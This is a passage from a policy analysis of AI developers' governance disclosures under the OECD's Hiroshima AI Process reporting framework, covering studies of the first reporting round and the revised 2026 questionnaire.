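Google adds that it periodically reports the results of such tests to "governance groups", so the results go beyond the team that built the model. But Google doesn't say which groups these are or what they can do about a bad result.

### Training, incidents and policy changes

On training, Microsoft reports that 99% of its employees had completed its compulsory ethics course by 22 January 2025. The course covers business conduct in general and includes a part on responsible AI. OpenAI reports that it trains new staff on security, privacy and acceptable use, and gives everyone yearly refreshers. Anthropic gives no completion rate, but it reports that it teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy and gives updates at company-wide meetings. Of the three, only Anthropic reports that everyone learns about its policy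 on catastrophic risk, so its answer is more informative about that risk than Microsoft's completion rate.

On incidents (4d), Microsoft says it reviews each one afterward. The reviewers sort repairs by severity into short-, medium- and long-term tasks, and a dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term ones until they are complete. Key executives see the results. OpenAI keeps investigation logs and looks for root causes, but only for "significant" reported incidents, a term it doesn't define. Anthropic provides only a link in response to this question.

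Microsoft also states that none of its AI incidents in 2024 came from malfunctions or ordinary use, and that all of them involved people trying to misuse its products. This claim depends heavily on what Microsoft counts as an incident. For example, if a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to a user who had no bad intent, the company might record a quality problem rather than an incident. Without a definition, readers can't compare the claim with other companies' figures.

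Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all report signing the same agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. None of the companies reports how often it has shared information under the agreement, which would have made their answers more useful. Microsoft does give one concrete case of public disclosure. It sued a group that had used stolen credentials to access generative AI services and resell that access, and in February 2025 it named four of the group's developers in an amended complaint.

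Microsoft answers the second half of 4a, on policy updates, with a dated history. It wrote its Responsible AI Standard in 2019, revised and published it in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and introduced new policies for models in 2024, partly to prepare for the EU's AI Act. Its Frontier Governance Framework followed in February 2025. Microsoft gives some reasons for past changes, but says only that it expects to update the framework "over time". OpenAI writes that it "regularly iterates" on its policies, without specifying how often.

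### The answers against the governance checklist

In the table below, "link only" means the company referred readers to another document, which may or may not contain the fact. "Absent" means the company answered in its own words but left out the fact, which may still appear in a policy it cites. The Google and Amazon columns cover the companies' answers on risk and testing but not those in part 4, so a dash there does not mean the company left the item out of its report.

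| Fact to look for | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable officer | Link only | – | Stated: Smith and Scott lead the council; a vice-president answers for each group | Absent | – |
| Body that decides on release | Link only | – | Absent | Stated in part: senior leaders make recommendations to management | – |
| Board or committee role | Link only | – | Stated: Environmental, Social, and Public Policy committee | Stated: Safety and Security Committee | – |
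| Power to halt, and escalation | Link only | – | Stated in part: anonymous channel for staff, but nobody named who can halt | Absent | – |
| Independence of safety reviewers | Link only | – | Stated in part: AI Red Team separate from product teams | Absent | – |
| Internal audit or external assurance | Link only | Stated in part: outside tests of models | Stated in part: certificate for two products | Stated in part: yearly security audit | Stated in part: outside tests of models |
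| Revision of policies | Link only | – | Stated in part: past revisions, no schedule | Absent | – |

Companies disclosed outside checks most widely, though only in part and mostly for models or security. Among the three companies with a full column, the board's role comes next, since Microsoft and OpenAI both name a committee. The power to halt a release is the least disclosed item, and none of the three identifies a person or body that can stop a launch over the objections of others. That power is arguably the most important item on the checklist, because a company's governance matters most when people disagree about whether to go ahead.

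Two of the three companies gave information about their boards without being asked, while none answered the question on policy updates with a schedule or a list of events that would lead to a revision. The wording of the form therefore can't fully explain the gaps. My guess is that companies find it easier to name a committee they have already announced publicly than to commit to a timetable that outsiders could hold them to.

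Some of the governance answers are specific to the company, while others could appear in a competitor's report. OpenAI's statement that its training helps "relevant employees understand their responsibilities" could have come from almost any large company, as could its promise to share information about incidents "when appropriate". A sentence about a "Deployment Safety Board established among OpenAI and Microsoft" could only have come from one of those two companies. Microsoft's "Quarterly Responsible AI Council meetings" are also specific, but "multiple avenues to raise concerns" is general.

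An overall ranking of the reports would be misleading because the same company can be specific on one item and vague on the next. Microsoft discloses more of the items on the checklist than OpenAI, in twice as many pages, but OpenAI reveals more about how a launch gets approved. Anthropic's column would look very different if the table counted linked documents, but it would then measure what Anthropic publishes in general rather than what it reported to the OECD. The policies that the other companies cite would also have to be counted.

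### Frontier developers that did not report

Meta, Mistral AI, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, do not appear among the 25 submissions that the OECD lists for 2025. Meta and Mistral AI knew about the questionnaire well before its launch because they had sat on the task force that informed it. Companies don't have to explain why they don't take part, and the OECD gives no reasons on the list.

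No Chinese developer is on the 2025 list either, because China is outside the groups of countries whose organisations may report.

The 2025 reports don't include Meta or Mistral AI, which had both released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it after discovering a problem, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. It therefore matters even more who can approve or stop a release at these two companies. They may describe their procedures elsewhere, so their absence isn't evidence that those procedures are weak. But the five 2025 reports all come from companies that mainly sell access to their most capable models, and they may not reflect how developers who give their models away govern releases.

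## What the studies of the first round found, September 2025 to January 2026

Three groups of researchers have studied the first round as a whole. OECD staff summarised 20 reports in September 2025. By then, academics in Japan had interviewed people at 11 of the reporting companies. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues published a study of 24 reports, which also included their own survey and interviews. All three groups found that companies valued the exercise and that readers have trouble comparing the reports. They differ on how much comparison the framework should encourage.

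### How the three studies worked

Perset and Fialho Esposito summarised the reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and called the results "preliminary insights". They covered the 20 reports filed by the end of May 2025, including those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Amazon's, which was filed in October. The OECD did not verify the answers, so the paper shows only what organisations claim to do. The OECD went further in its press release, announcing that leading developers are "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure".

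The Japanese team asked why companies had reported and how much work it took. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at seven Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The interviews took place online in April and May 2025 and lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. They spoke as individuals, on condition of anonymity. In a few cases the researchers could speak only to someone at a company's Japanese branch, who may not have known why the company had answered as it did.

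On 3 June 2025, most of the interviewees met government officials and academics at the University of Tokyo under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not identify the speaker. The study's design is good for learning about motives and costs, because the interviewees had done the work themselves. But they all came from companies that had chosen to report, so the interviews can't explain why other companies did not. The team also approached the remaining eight organisations that had reported by the end of April, including Anthropic, but got no interviews with them.

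Bogen and colleagues studied all 24 reports filed by late November 2025. They wrote for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on technology policy. (Infosys, an Indian IT company, filed the 25th and last report of the first round on 29 December, according to the OECD's list.) The researchers also wanted to include people who had not reported, so they interviewed people who had helped design the framework, representatives of civil society, and practitioners at large developers and deployers.

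The survey drew 110 responses, and its questions depended on what each respondent knew. People who had filed a report described the experience, while people who had never heard of the framework answered whether they would consider using it. The survey used convenience sampling, which means recruiting whoever is easy to reach, here through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. That figure doesn't apply to the AI field as a whole, where awareness is probably lower than among people who follow such channels.

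In their published list of survey questions, Bogen and colleagues asked organisations that had reported whether doing so had helped to change their own policies. This question comes close to measuring whether the framework changes anything, but the published findings contain no tally of the answers.

The Brookings study discloses several ties to companies it examined. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are general, unrestricted donors to Brookings. Joshua Meltzer, a co-author, worked on the study as a senior fellow there and had moved to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, by the time it came out. The study also thanks Amanda Craig for feedback. She is apparently the Microsoft policy director whom the OECD quoted in support of the framework in its press release. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings, and some of the study's sharpest criticism falls on large developers.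 Its recommendations are gentler, suggesting that companies disclose any independent audits they have had but not proposing that the OECD check their answers.

### What organisations reported about their governance

Most of the first 19 organisations either added AI to their existing risk management or set up a dedicated AI governance framework, according to the OECD's early summary. The OECD didn't count how many chose each approach.

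Whether a company manages AI risks through its existing risk management system or a dedicated framework affects who is responsible for them. An existing system sends AI risks to the committees that already handle legal, financial and operational risks, and from there to the board, though possibly as one item among many. A dedicated framework allows for specialists and AI-specific rules, such as capability thresholds, but somebody has to connect it to the board. A good answer to question 4a would make clear which approach a company uses, though many companies probably combine them.

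The OECD's earlier summary found board oversight only "in some instances". *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's list of ten findings that accompanied the September paper, includes board-level oversight alongside dedicated teams and specialised committees without that qualification. Only one more report, from the Canadian company TELUS Digital, had arrived in between, so the change is almost certainly in the wording and not in the number of boards involved.

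The ten findings contain other claims that a single round of reports can't support. According to the OECD, governance and incident management efforts "are expanding", investment in safety research is growing, and companies show more willingness to share lessons from failures. These claims describe change over time, but in September 2025 there was no earlier round to compare with. At most, companies reported that they had expanded their efforts, which they are likely to report in any year.

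The OECD's findings on staff training and incident response are more reliable. The OECD lists both as common features of the organisations' governance, and adds that some organisations use outside audits or expert panels to validate their risk management. These summaries mostly use words like "most", "some" and "several" instead of counts, so a reader can't tell whether "some" means three organisations or nine.

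Bogen and colleagues give a better picture of the 19 reporters that are not frontier developers, because they sort these reporters by type of business. Telecoms operators and IT services firms placed AI within their existing risk management. They described ethics committees, legal review, security procedures and coordination between departments, and emphasized hierarchy and compliance with national rules, but wrote little about risks specific to AI. The report from KDDI, a Japanese telecoms operator, fits this description in at least one respect, since it starts from the corporate group's AI principles and sorts risks by use case (KDDI, 2025).

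The telecoms operators' answers can come closer than some frontier developers' to showing a line of responsibility from a project team to senior management. But an operator that classifies risks by use case decides whether AI is suitable for a particular service, while a frontier developer has to decide whether to train or release a model that other people will use for purposes the developer can't foresee. The telecoms reports don't show how decisions about training or releasing such a model should be made.

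Companies that sell software to other businesses have a different difficulty, because responsibility falls partly on their customers, whose governance doesn't appear in the report. Salesforce (2025) points out in its first answer that its customers can tailor AI systems and use them in many contexts, and it recommends that developers carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. Several suppliers of this kind found the questions about training data and model development less relevant.

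Smaller developers often wrote in detail about testing but very little about governance structures. Bogen and colleagues suggest that this reflects limited resources and less mature processes. That is plausible, although a firm with eight employees may have no governance structure to describe. Some small firms wrote audit-style reports that cite many standards, apparently to look more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed real content with promotion.

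Some reports contain very little about the organisation's own AI governance. TELUS Digital marked multiple sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems, yet its 43-page report is the second longest of the 24. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy, used its nine pages to outline how it advises clients. Both count as participants in the framework, so fewer than 24 organisations described their own handling of advanced AI.

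The OECD concluded that larger technology firms tend to have more advanced practices. The reports don't rule out a simpler explanation, that large firms have more staff to write about their practices.

### How the 24 reports differ

The table below combines the counts by Bogen and colleagues with the page numbers in their annex.

| Feature | Count among 24 reports |
|---|---|
| Country | Japan 9, United States 7, Canada 2, Germany 2, and one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea |
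| Size of organisation | 18 large (250 or more employees), 3 medium (50 to 249), 3 micro (fewer than 10) |
| Length | 9 to 60 pages; half have 17 pages or fewer |
| Scope | 13 company-wide, 10 hybrid (company policies plus specific models), 1 focused on models |
| Viewpoint | 8 written mainly as a developer, 6 mainly as a deployer, 10 mixed or other |
| Links | About a third link extensively to outside sources |
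| Cross-references | About a third refer back to their own earlier answers |

The nine Japanese reports are 10 to 18 pages long, while the seven American ones range from 10 to 60 pages, and four of those have 28 or more.

A report's scope and viewpoint matter more than its length. If a reader wants to know who approves an AI system, a company-wide report might name an ethics committee that reviews every kind of project, while a report on a family of models might name the head of the research group. Both answers would be true, but they describe different levels of the company. Viewpoint similarly affects answers about incidents. A developer may have in mind a flaw in its model that affects thousands of customers, while a deployer may have in mind a chatbot that gave one customer the wrong refund.

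The counts give a rough estimate of how often this problem arises. If a reader picks two of the 24 reports at random, the chance that both are company-wide is 28%, and the chance that both take the developer's view or both take the deployer's is 16%. These figures somewhat understate how comparable the reports are, because a hybrid report includes some company-wide material that a reader could extract. Even so, a reader who picks two reports without checking their scope will usually be comparing different things.

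Some organisations linked to further detail about an answer they had already given, some linked in place of an answer, and some hardly linked at all. Large firms with a lot of published documentation linked the most. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that a company that answers to several disclosure schemes has good reason to want one durable set of documents for all of them. But they also found that extensive linking makes it harder to compare companies or to follow one company over time.

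### Less detail from the companies under most scrutiny

Bogen and colleagues write that, when a framework is open to interpretation, companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information". They observed two patterns among companies that develop foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Some wrote at length about their governance but relied on documents they publish at their own discretion, such as safety frameworks and system cards (reports on a particular model's tests and limits), and were vague about how these work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that directed readers to links.

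Anthropic's report (2025) is the clearest case of short answers and links, although the company publishes a lot about its safety policies. OpenAI's report fits the other pattern in part, because its answers on risk rely heavily on its Preparedness Framework. Microsoft fits neither pattern well. It is under as much scrutiny as almost any technology company, and it filed the longest report, with names and case numbers.

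Scrutiny could reduce detail because a lawyer who expects journalists and regulators to read every sentence has reason to prefer wording that the company has already published and cleared. But a company with many published documents can also save time by linking to them, however closely it is watched. The same companies tend to have both the scrutiny and the documents, so 24 reports are too few to separate the two explanations, and the "may" in the claim is appropriate.

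The form also encouraged answers with little detail. Bogen and colleagues point out that many questions ask whether an organisation does something, but not what exactly it does. Companies tended to reply that they have privacy policies, for example, without explaining how they hide personal details in training data. Bogen and colleagues found this even more evident in the questions on accountability and risk, where the answers revealed little about how companies assign responsibility and make sure that people fulfil it.

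Even the detailed answers had further weaknesses. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already do from what they plan or are piloting. If a company writes that a review committee "assesses high-risk systems", the committee may have met every month for three years, or it may exist only in a proposal. Figures were also rare. Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but seldom gave error rates or benchmark results that would show whether these work. For governance, the equivalent figures would be how many launches a committee reviewed and how many it delayed. Among the frontier developers' answers, Microsoft's count of sensitive-use cases comes closest.

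### How many items can be compared across five frontier developers

The governance checklist can be used to measure the comparability problem. For each of its seven items, the test is whether a reader can compare all five frontier developers using only their 2025 reports.

The answer is none of the seven, because Anthropic's report contains only links for every item on the checklist, regardless of what the other four companies wrote.

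A more generous test leaves out Anthropic and accepts partial answers. An item then qualifies if Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all give at least some information on it. Microsoft and OpenAI both do so for only two items, the board's role and outside checks, so at most two can qualify. Outside checks do, because all four companies describe some. The board's role qualifies only if Google and Amazon also describe theirs.

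Differences in scope reduce the count further. Under outside checks, Microsoft reports a certificate for two workplace products, OpenAI reports a yearly security audit, and Google (2025) and Amazon report outside tests of particular models. All four describe outside tests of models, so the item could be narrowed to those, but METR's evaluation of Amazon's Nova Premier model does not show who at Amazon can overrule a launch.

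| What counts as comparable | Developers | Items out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| The fact appears in every company's own report | All five | 0 |
| The same, with Anthropic left out and partial answers accepted | Four | 1 or 2 |
| The same, and the answers describe the same kind of arrangement | Four | 0 or 1 |

Only the board's role could pass the last test, and the comparison would be shallow because Microsoft and OpenAI each name a committee without explaining how much power it has. Readers are less likely to find equivalent information in Amazon's report because it focuses on the company's Nova models.

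Following the links would improve the result. Anthropic's answer to question 1f, for example, refers to a section on external evaluations, so outside testing of models would probably become comparable across all five companies. But the reader would also have to open the policies that the other four companies cite, and would be comparing documents with different purposes and dates. The questionnaire would then serve mainly as an index to the companies' websites, which has some value, but the G7 and the OECD set out to produce comparable answers.

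The test is demanding because all the companies must meet it at once, so one company that answers with a link can reduce the count to zero. A customer choosing between Microsoft and OpenAI could compare two of the seven items, which is better but still few.

### Why companies reported and how much work it took

The interviews by Ema and colleagues help to explain why the answers differ so much. The companies were writing for different readers. The researchers identified five audiences:

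- international bodies such as the OECD;
- governments and regulators;
- business customers and technical partners;
- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs;
- the company's own staff.

The questionnaire doesn't specify a reader, so companies can reasonably answer it in different ways. A company writing for regulators has reason to explain its governance structure and risk procedures, and may hope to influence the rules. One writing for business customers will concentrate on testing and contracts. One writing for the public needs plain language and familiar examples, and may leave out the committee structure.

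Companies also gave more general reasons for taking part. The University of Tokyo's *Practical AI Governance from the Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), a flyer for reporting organisations, quotes NTT as saying that managing AI risks "is not a competitive area but a collaborative one". Microsoft says it wants to advance shared international norms. These companies are promoting their own participation, so their statements are weaker evidence of motive than the anonymous interviews.

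The amount of work depended on what each company had already written down. Some could mostly reorganise public material, while others had to collect information internally and write new documents. In their slides for an OECD workshop on 11 June 2025, Ema and colleagues add that some internal practices had no documentation, or none that an outsider could follow. Japanese companies in particular had trouble getting internal approval, and the deadline came just after their financial year ended in March. Several interviewees also found that colleagues didn't understand what the framework was for, which made it harder to persuade them to help.

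Interviewees were unsure whether the questions were about a specific AI system or the whole company, whether to answer as a developer or a provider, and how much detail to include. After reading other companies' reports, some noticed that the level of detail varied widely, and a few suggested a page or word limit. Companies also used "safety", "quality" and "transparency" with different meanings, which caused problems.

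Many companies found preparing the report just as valuable as publishing it. To fill in the form, legal, technical and policy staff had to agree on an account of how the company manages AI risk. The OECD reports the same benefit and describes it as unexpected. Several participants mentioned clearer roles and better communication between technical, legal and executive teams. *Reporting Framework*, a page by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that promotes the scheme, lists this benefit among the framework's main values.

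This benefit could be considerable for governance, because a company that hasn't settled who approves a model release will discover the gap when someone has to write the answer. However, the evidence consists of statements by people who had chosen to complete the form and had just spent weeks on it. No study compared companies that reported with similar companies that didn't, or checked whether anyone's responsibilities changed.

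### The dispute over flexibility and scoring

The main argument for an open form is that it encourages participation. The OECD let each organisation choose its own scope, and first-round participants included a school, consultancies, telecoms operators and most of the best-known American AI developers. Interviewees told Ema and colleagues that the broad definition of "advanced AI systems" had also let the framework keep up with technical changes such as small language models and AI agents. A form written in 2024 with fixed questions about large chatbots might have needed revision within a year.

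Business at OECD, which represents business at the OECD, welcomed a common format for voluntary reporting "at the discretion of individual organizations" in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025). It argued that the format can make risk measures easier to compare. This was a prediction, since the statement came out on 14 April 2025, before the OECD had published any reports, and the first round didn't bear it out for governance.

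Flexibility has drawbacks for companies as well as for readers. Bogen and colleagues heard that an open form can put organisations off, because they must first decide what to include and how to present it, and small firms have little time for that. A company with strong practices also gains less from reporting if readers can't tell its report from a weak one. Companies with gaps in their governance have reason to resist comparable questions that would expose them, so they are likely to defend flexibility most firmly, though other companies will defend it too.

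Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework had reported by late November 2025, even though they knew the form well and it was flexible. This suggests that the design of the questions matters less to a company's decision than whether it sees a reason to report, though it doesn't show that a stricter form would have attracted as many reporters.

Scoring was more contentious. At the June meeting in Tokyo, Ema and colleagues presented a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants objected strongly. The OECD later recorded the same opposition among reporting organisations. The objections fall into three arguments:

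- A company that admits a weakness could lose points for its honesty, so a ranking would reward reports that admit nothing.
- Companies would write to the scoring criteria. Ema and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.
- Companies differ in business model, industry and culture, and one scale can't treat a telecoms operator and a model developer fairly.

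These are good arguments against a single overall score, particularly the one about honesty. In a voluntary scheme, a company that expects a low rank can just stop filing. But the arguments apply much less to comparing individual facts. Whether a company names the person who can halt a release doesn't depend on its industry or national culture, and recording the answer doesn't rank anybody. It would even be good if companies tailored their reports to such an item, since they could only do well on it by naming the person.

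The objections to ranking came from the companies that the researchers would have ranked, and the study doesn't record a customer, investor or campaign group asking for the ranking to be dropped. Ema and colleagues largely accepted the companies' position. They recommend treating a report as a public good and as "credit for transparency efforts", and they would leave external audits to mechanisms outside the framework. But they accept that somebody should check the accuracy of the answers, as long as the evaluation takes each company's circumstances into account. One participant told them that some consistency may be necessary for the framework to stay credible.

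Bogen and colleagues are more open to distinguishing good reports from bad ones. They argue that a disclosure scheme becomes more valuable when there is enough common ground to identify the best performers. They suggest that civil society organisations could recognise companies with sufficient reporting and strong governance, and propose that governments and large customers consider good reports in procurement, partnership and funding decisions. Any of these would require someone to judge the reports, which is close to what the companies in Tokyo had opposed.

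### The detail that reports should contain

Both teams proposed changes that would leave the form fairly open. Ema and colleagues want each organisation to state its main audience at the start of its report, and they propose a shared glossary and a less repetitive questionnaire. Stating the audience would be easy and would help readers understand why a report omits the board, but it wouldn't supply the missing information.

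Bogen and colleagues recommend worked examples of good reporting, along with a small set of minimum expectations or more specific sub-questions. For example, they list seven points that an answer about risk could cover. Four concern authority within the organisation: the independence of safety teams, decisions and escalation in high-risk situations, the roles responsible at each stage of a system's life, and oversight by the board. The other three are how the organisation decides which risks come first, which harms its governance addresses, and which measures go beyond the legal minimum.

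The wording of the study's questions is still loose in places. For example, a single sentence naming a committee would be enough to show that a report "discusses" board oversight. A sub-question on what the committee decided in the past year would be much harder to answer with boilerplate.

They also want companies to answer in the report itself, even if that means copying text from an existing document, and to explain briefly what any link contains. They want companies to separate existing practices from planned ones and describe how their governance has changed over time. If Anthropic had followed the advice on copying, it might have filled most of its column in the checklist with almost no effort, because the text already existed.

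Asking for more detail could drive away small organisations. The paper suggests separate guidance for developers, deployers and advisory firms, with a shorter "HAIP-lite" form for organisations that struggle with the main one. This would ease most of the conflict between participation and comparability, because frontier developers would still get the harder questions.

The paper also questions the yearly cycle, suggesting that companies could update their reports after a major change, such as a large jump in capability or a serious incident, instead of on a fixed date. Interviewees in Japan also doubted annual reporting, mainly because answers might go out of date. An update after an incident would be especially useful for governance, because that is when outsiders most want to know who made the decisions. However, a company's lawyers would be least willing to publish anything new at that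 point, and the OECD cannot require an update under the framework.

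## The revised questionnaire of May 2026

Bogen and colleagues published their recommendations in January 2026, and by March the OECD was piloting a new version of the questionnaire. It announced on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page that it was streamlining the form and invited organisations to take part in the pilot. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, at an event organised by Tech7, a technology industry forum, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers.

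Organisations from seven countries took part in the pilot, and individual experts gave advice. The launch announcement doesn't give the number of organisations or their requests, whereas the OECD's report on the 2024 pilot gave both. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, many of them French, such as the consultancy Capgemini and the Paris transport operator RATP. Mistral AI and Cohere, which had not reported in 2025, also pledged. The OECD asked organisations that wanted to be in its next analysis to report by 1 September 2026, and later set a cut-off of 15 January 2027 for its analytical report.

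### Boxes, roles, tools and agents

The OECD kept the seven parts of the questionnaire and reduced the numbered questions from 39 to 31. The governance part has five questions instead of eight. However, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* contains 43 lettered follow-ups, so the form isn't much shorter. It is probably quicker to complete because many questions now have boxes to tick, often with space for text underneath. The OECD had used this format in the 2024 draft but mostly dropped it from version 1.

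Respondents start by choosing one or more roles. Model developers design, build and train AI models, application developers build products or services that use those models, and deployers put the applications to use. Icons next to each question show which roles the OECD recommends it for. The OECD recommends all but one question for model developers (the exception is on telling users that they are dealing with AI), all but one for application developers (the exception is on the sources of training data), and all but nine for deployers. It recommends all five governance questions for every role.

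It is less clear whether organisations may leave the other questions blank. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still required an answer to every question, so a deployer would presumably choose "not applicable" where the form allows it.

Nearly every question also has a field for tools and metrics, where companies can cite entries from the OECD's public Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI or submit new ones. This could be useful for claims about testing, since outsiders can look up what a named tool measures. The field adds little on governance. For example, it is hard to see what a company would enter in it under the question about boards and executives.

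The other main addition is a set of questions on AI agents, which are systems that can plan, use tools and act with some autonomy. In question 14, organisations state whether they develop or deploy agents and tick the controls they apply, such as limits on an agent's actions, human approval for sensitive steps, monitoring and logging. The list includes a "Not currently implemented" box, making it one of the few where a company can easily admit to a gap.

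### The governance questions compared

| Version 1 | Version 2.0 | What the OECD now asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 4a: governance framework and policy updates | 21 and 21.A | Boxes for the board, executives, senior management, a council or committee, and independent advisers; text on authority, accountability and policy reviews |
| 4b: staff training | 22 and 22.A | Yes or no, then the methods, with confidential channels for concerns among the examples |
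| 4c: telling users and the public about risk policies | 15.A, in the transparency part | A box for published risk management policies, and links |
| 4d: records of incidents | 23 and 23.A | Yes or no, then how the company uses the records; it may add when incidents go to senior leadership |
| 4e and 4f: sharing information about incidents and risks | 3 to 3D, in the part on risk identification | Boxes for who has access to reporting channels and how the company shares information |
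| 4g: sharing research and best practices | 24 and 24.A | Yes or no, then a description |
| 4h: technical standards | 25 and 25.A | Yes or no, a list of standards, then a description |

The most important changes are in 21.A, where a company now has to explain which roles or bodies only advise, which decide, and which have "final accountability for AI risk-related decisions". In version 1, the OECD did not define "governance framework", and Microsoft described its council and board committee under the question on staff training. A company that reads the new 21.A carefully would describe such bodies there.

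In Question 2.A, in the part on risk identification, companies describe how they decide to deploy a model or system, including who has the authority, what evidence they require, who must sign off, and which safeguards must be in place. The closest question in version 1 covered only the testing. A full answer from OpenAI would identify who decides on its launches, which its 2025 report did not specify.

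Both questions pack several requests into one text box, a weakness version 1 shared. Question 2.A also begins with "Please briefly describe". A company could write a paragraph on its evidence and safeguards without saying who decides.

The OECD now mentions the board of directors and final accountability in the questionnaire, but it doesn't ask companies about internal audit or the power to stop a release. "Independent auditors" appear only in two lists of outsiders, those who may have access to reporting channels (3A) and those the company may work with on risks that affect society widely (6). "Assurance" is one example of the evidence a company might require before deployment.

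The question about sign-offs is the closest to one about halting a release, because someone who can refuse to sign can in effect delay a launch. Question 13 also has a box for emergency controls on agents, such as the ability to interrupt a sequence of actions. But an engineer's power to cut off a misbehaving agent is very different from a safety lead's power to block a launch that the chief executive wants.

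The next table applies the governance checklist to both versions.

| Fact to look for | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable officer | No | Yes, in 21.A, though a company can answer with a committee |
| Body that decides on release | No | Yes, in 2.A |
| Board or committee role | No | Yes, in 21 and 21.A, but not what information reaches directors |
| Power to halt, and escalation | No | In part: escalation in 7A and optionally in 23.A, nothing on who can halt |
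| Independence of safety reviewers | No | No |
| Internal audit or external assurance | In part | In part: assurance as an example in 2.A, standards in 25 |
| Revision of policies | Yes | Yes, in 21.A |

Version 2.0 therefore covers four items and parts of two others, while version 1 covered one item and part of another. The "independent advisory body" box in question 21 doesn't fill the gap on safety reviewers, because outside advisers may never see a model before its release.

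### What a tick can and can't show

In version 1, readers could learn very little from a company's silence about its board. Version 2.0 gives every respondent a box labelled "Board of Directors oversight" to tick or leave empty, so an empty box is much better evidence than silence in prose. Readers can also count the ticks. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD paper by three OECD staff members, argues that combining boxes with text makes practices easier to compare, because readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

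Readers can learn very little from a ticked box alone about how the practice works. OpenAI and Microsoft could both tick the box for the board, although their 2025 reports gave their board committees different roles. A company whose directors receive one brief update on AI a year could tick it too. The OECD doesn't define oversight or explain the difference between "executive" and "senior management" oversight, which have separate boxes. The box for a "governance council or committee" is even less clear, because it applies equally to a committee of directors and a committee of executives.

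Listing the possible answers also prompts companies to choose them. Under version 1, a company had to think of mentioning the board without being prompted. Version 2.0 lists board oversight alongside other arrangements that a responsible company would like to claim, and Question 21 has no box for "none of these". The number of companies claiming board oversight will therefore probably be higher even if no board has changed its behaviour, so it would be a mistake to read a rise between the two rounds as progress.

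The list of safeguards for lawful data use (9.A) includes a box for AI training that makes "non-consumptive use" of the underlying data. That reads more like a position in a copyright dispute than a safeguard, but a count of ticked boxes would treat it the same as the safeguards.

The text boxes make the tick-box answers more useful by showing how much organisations' practices differ. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 20 of the 26 organisations in the second round that build or deploy agents have specific practices for identifying the risks, by their own account. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and systems that an agent can reach.

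### Which recommendations the OECD took up

The revision matches some of what Bogen and colleagues recommended, but this doesn't show that their study caused the changes. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page credits feedback from stakeholders and the pilot, and work on the new form may have started before the study came out.

The more specific sub-questions match the study's recommendations most clearly, and 21.A and 2.A are the best examples. The OECD also added board oversight and decision-making authority, two of the points the study recommended that answers cover. The questionnaire only partly covers a third point, the roles responsible at each stage of a system's life. Question 7 has a table of six stages, from planning to monitoring, but companies fill it with tools, metrics and practices instead of the people responsible. The questionnaire does not cover the independence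 of safety teams.

The study had also recommended separate guidance for developers, deployers and advisory firms. The role icons partly provide this, although a consultancy that only advises others has to choose "Other". The OECD simplified the one form for everybody instead of creating a separate "HAIP-lite" form for small organisations.

Several recommendations about the quality of answers had little effect on the form:

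- Many questions contain short examples in brackets, but there are no worked examples of a good answer.
- The instructions don't tell companies to answer in the report itself or to explain what a link contains. Some follow-ups ask only for links.
- Companies don't have to separate current practices from plans, except in a few places such as 26.A, where they may mention that a way of informing users is still in testing.
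- There is no question about how governance has changed since the last report.
- Companies that have had an independent audit still have no prompt to name the auditor or describe the findings.

These omissions matter more for governance than they might for security or watermarks. A frontier developer could tick "Board of Directors oversight", answer 21.A with a link to its own policy, and still produce a report that is no easier to compare than Anthropic's was in 2025.

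The OECD still invites companies to update their reports annually, although Bogen and colleagues had suggested updates after major changes or incidents. It now asks in 21.A how often companies review their policies, and gives incidents and new regulation as examples of triggers. Readers therefore learn each company's review schedule but don't get a new report when something goes wrong.

Ema and colleagues had proposed that each report state its main audience, but version 2.0 has no field for this. The form goes some way towards the shared glossary they proposed, as it defines the three roles, red-teaming and AI agents. Each company still defines "unreasonable" risk for itself, but 1A now requires an explanation of the thresholds or decision criteria behind the definition, a clear improvement on version 1.

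### Small firms and frontier developers

The OECD wants version 2.0 to reach "beyond large model developers", according to its press release, and is mainly targeting small and medium-sized firms. First-round participation had been modest. In *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, the French magazine Alliancy compares the framework to a language that still needs speakers, and quotes OECD Deputy Secretary-General Yasushi Masaki saying that the change was meant to encourage firms with fewer resources. The form also has an optional field for the staff time and money spent on compliance, which could eventually show whether the work is too much for these firms.

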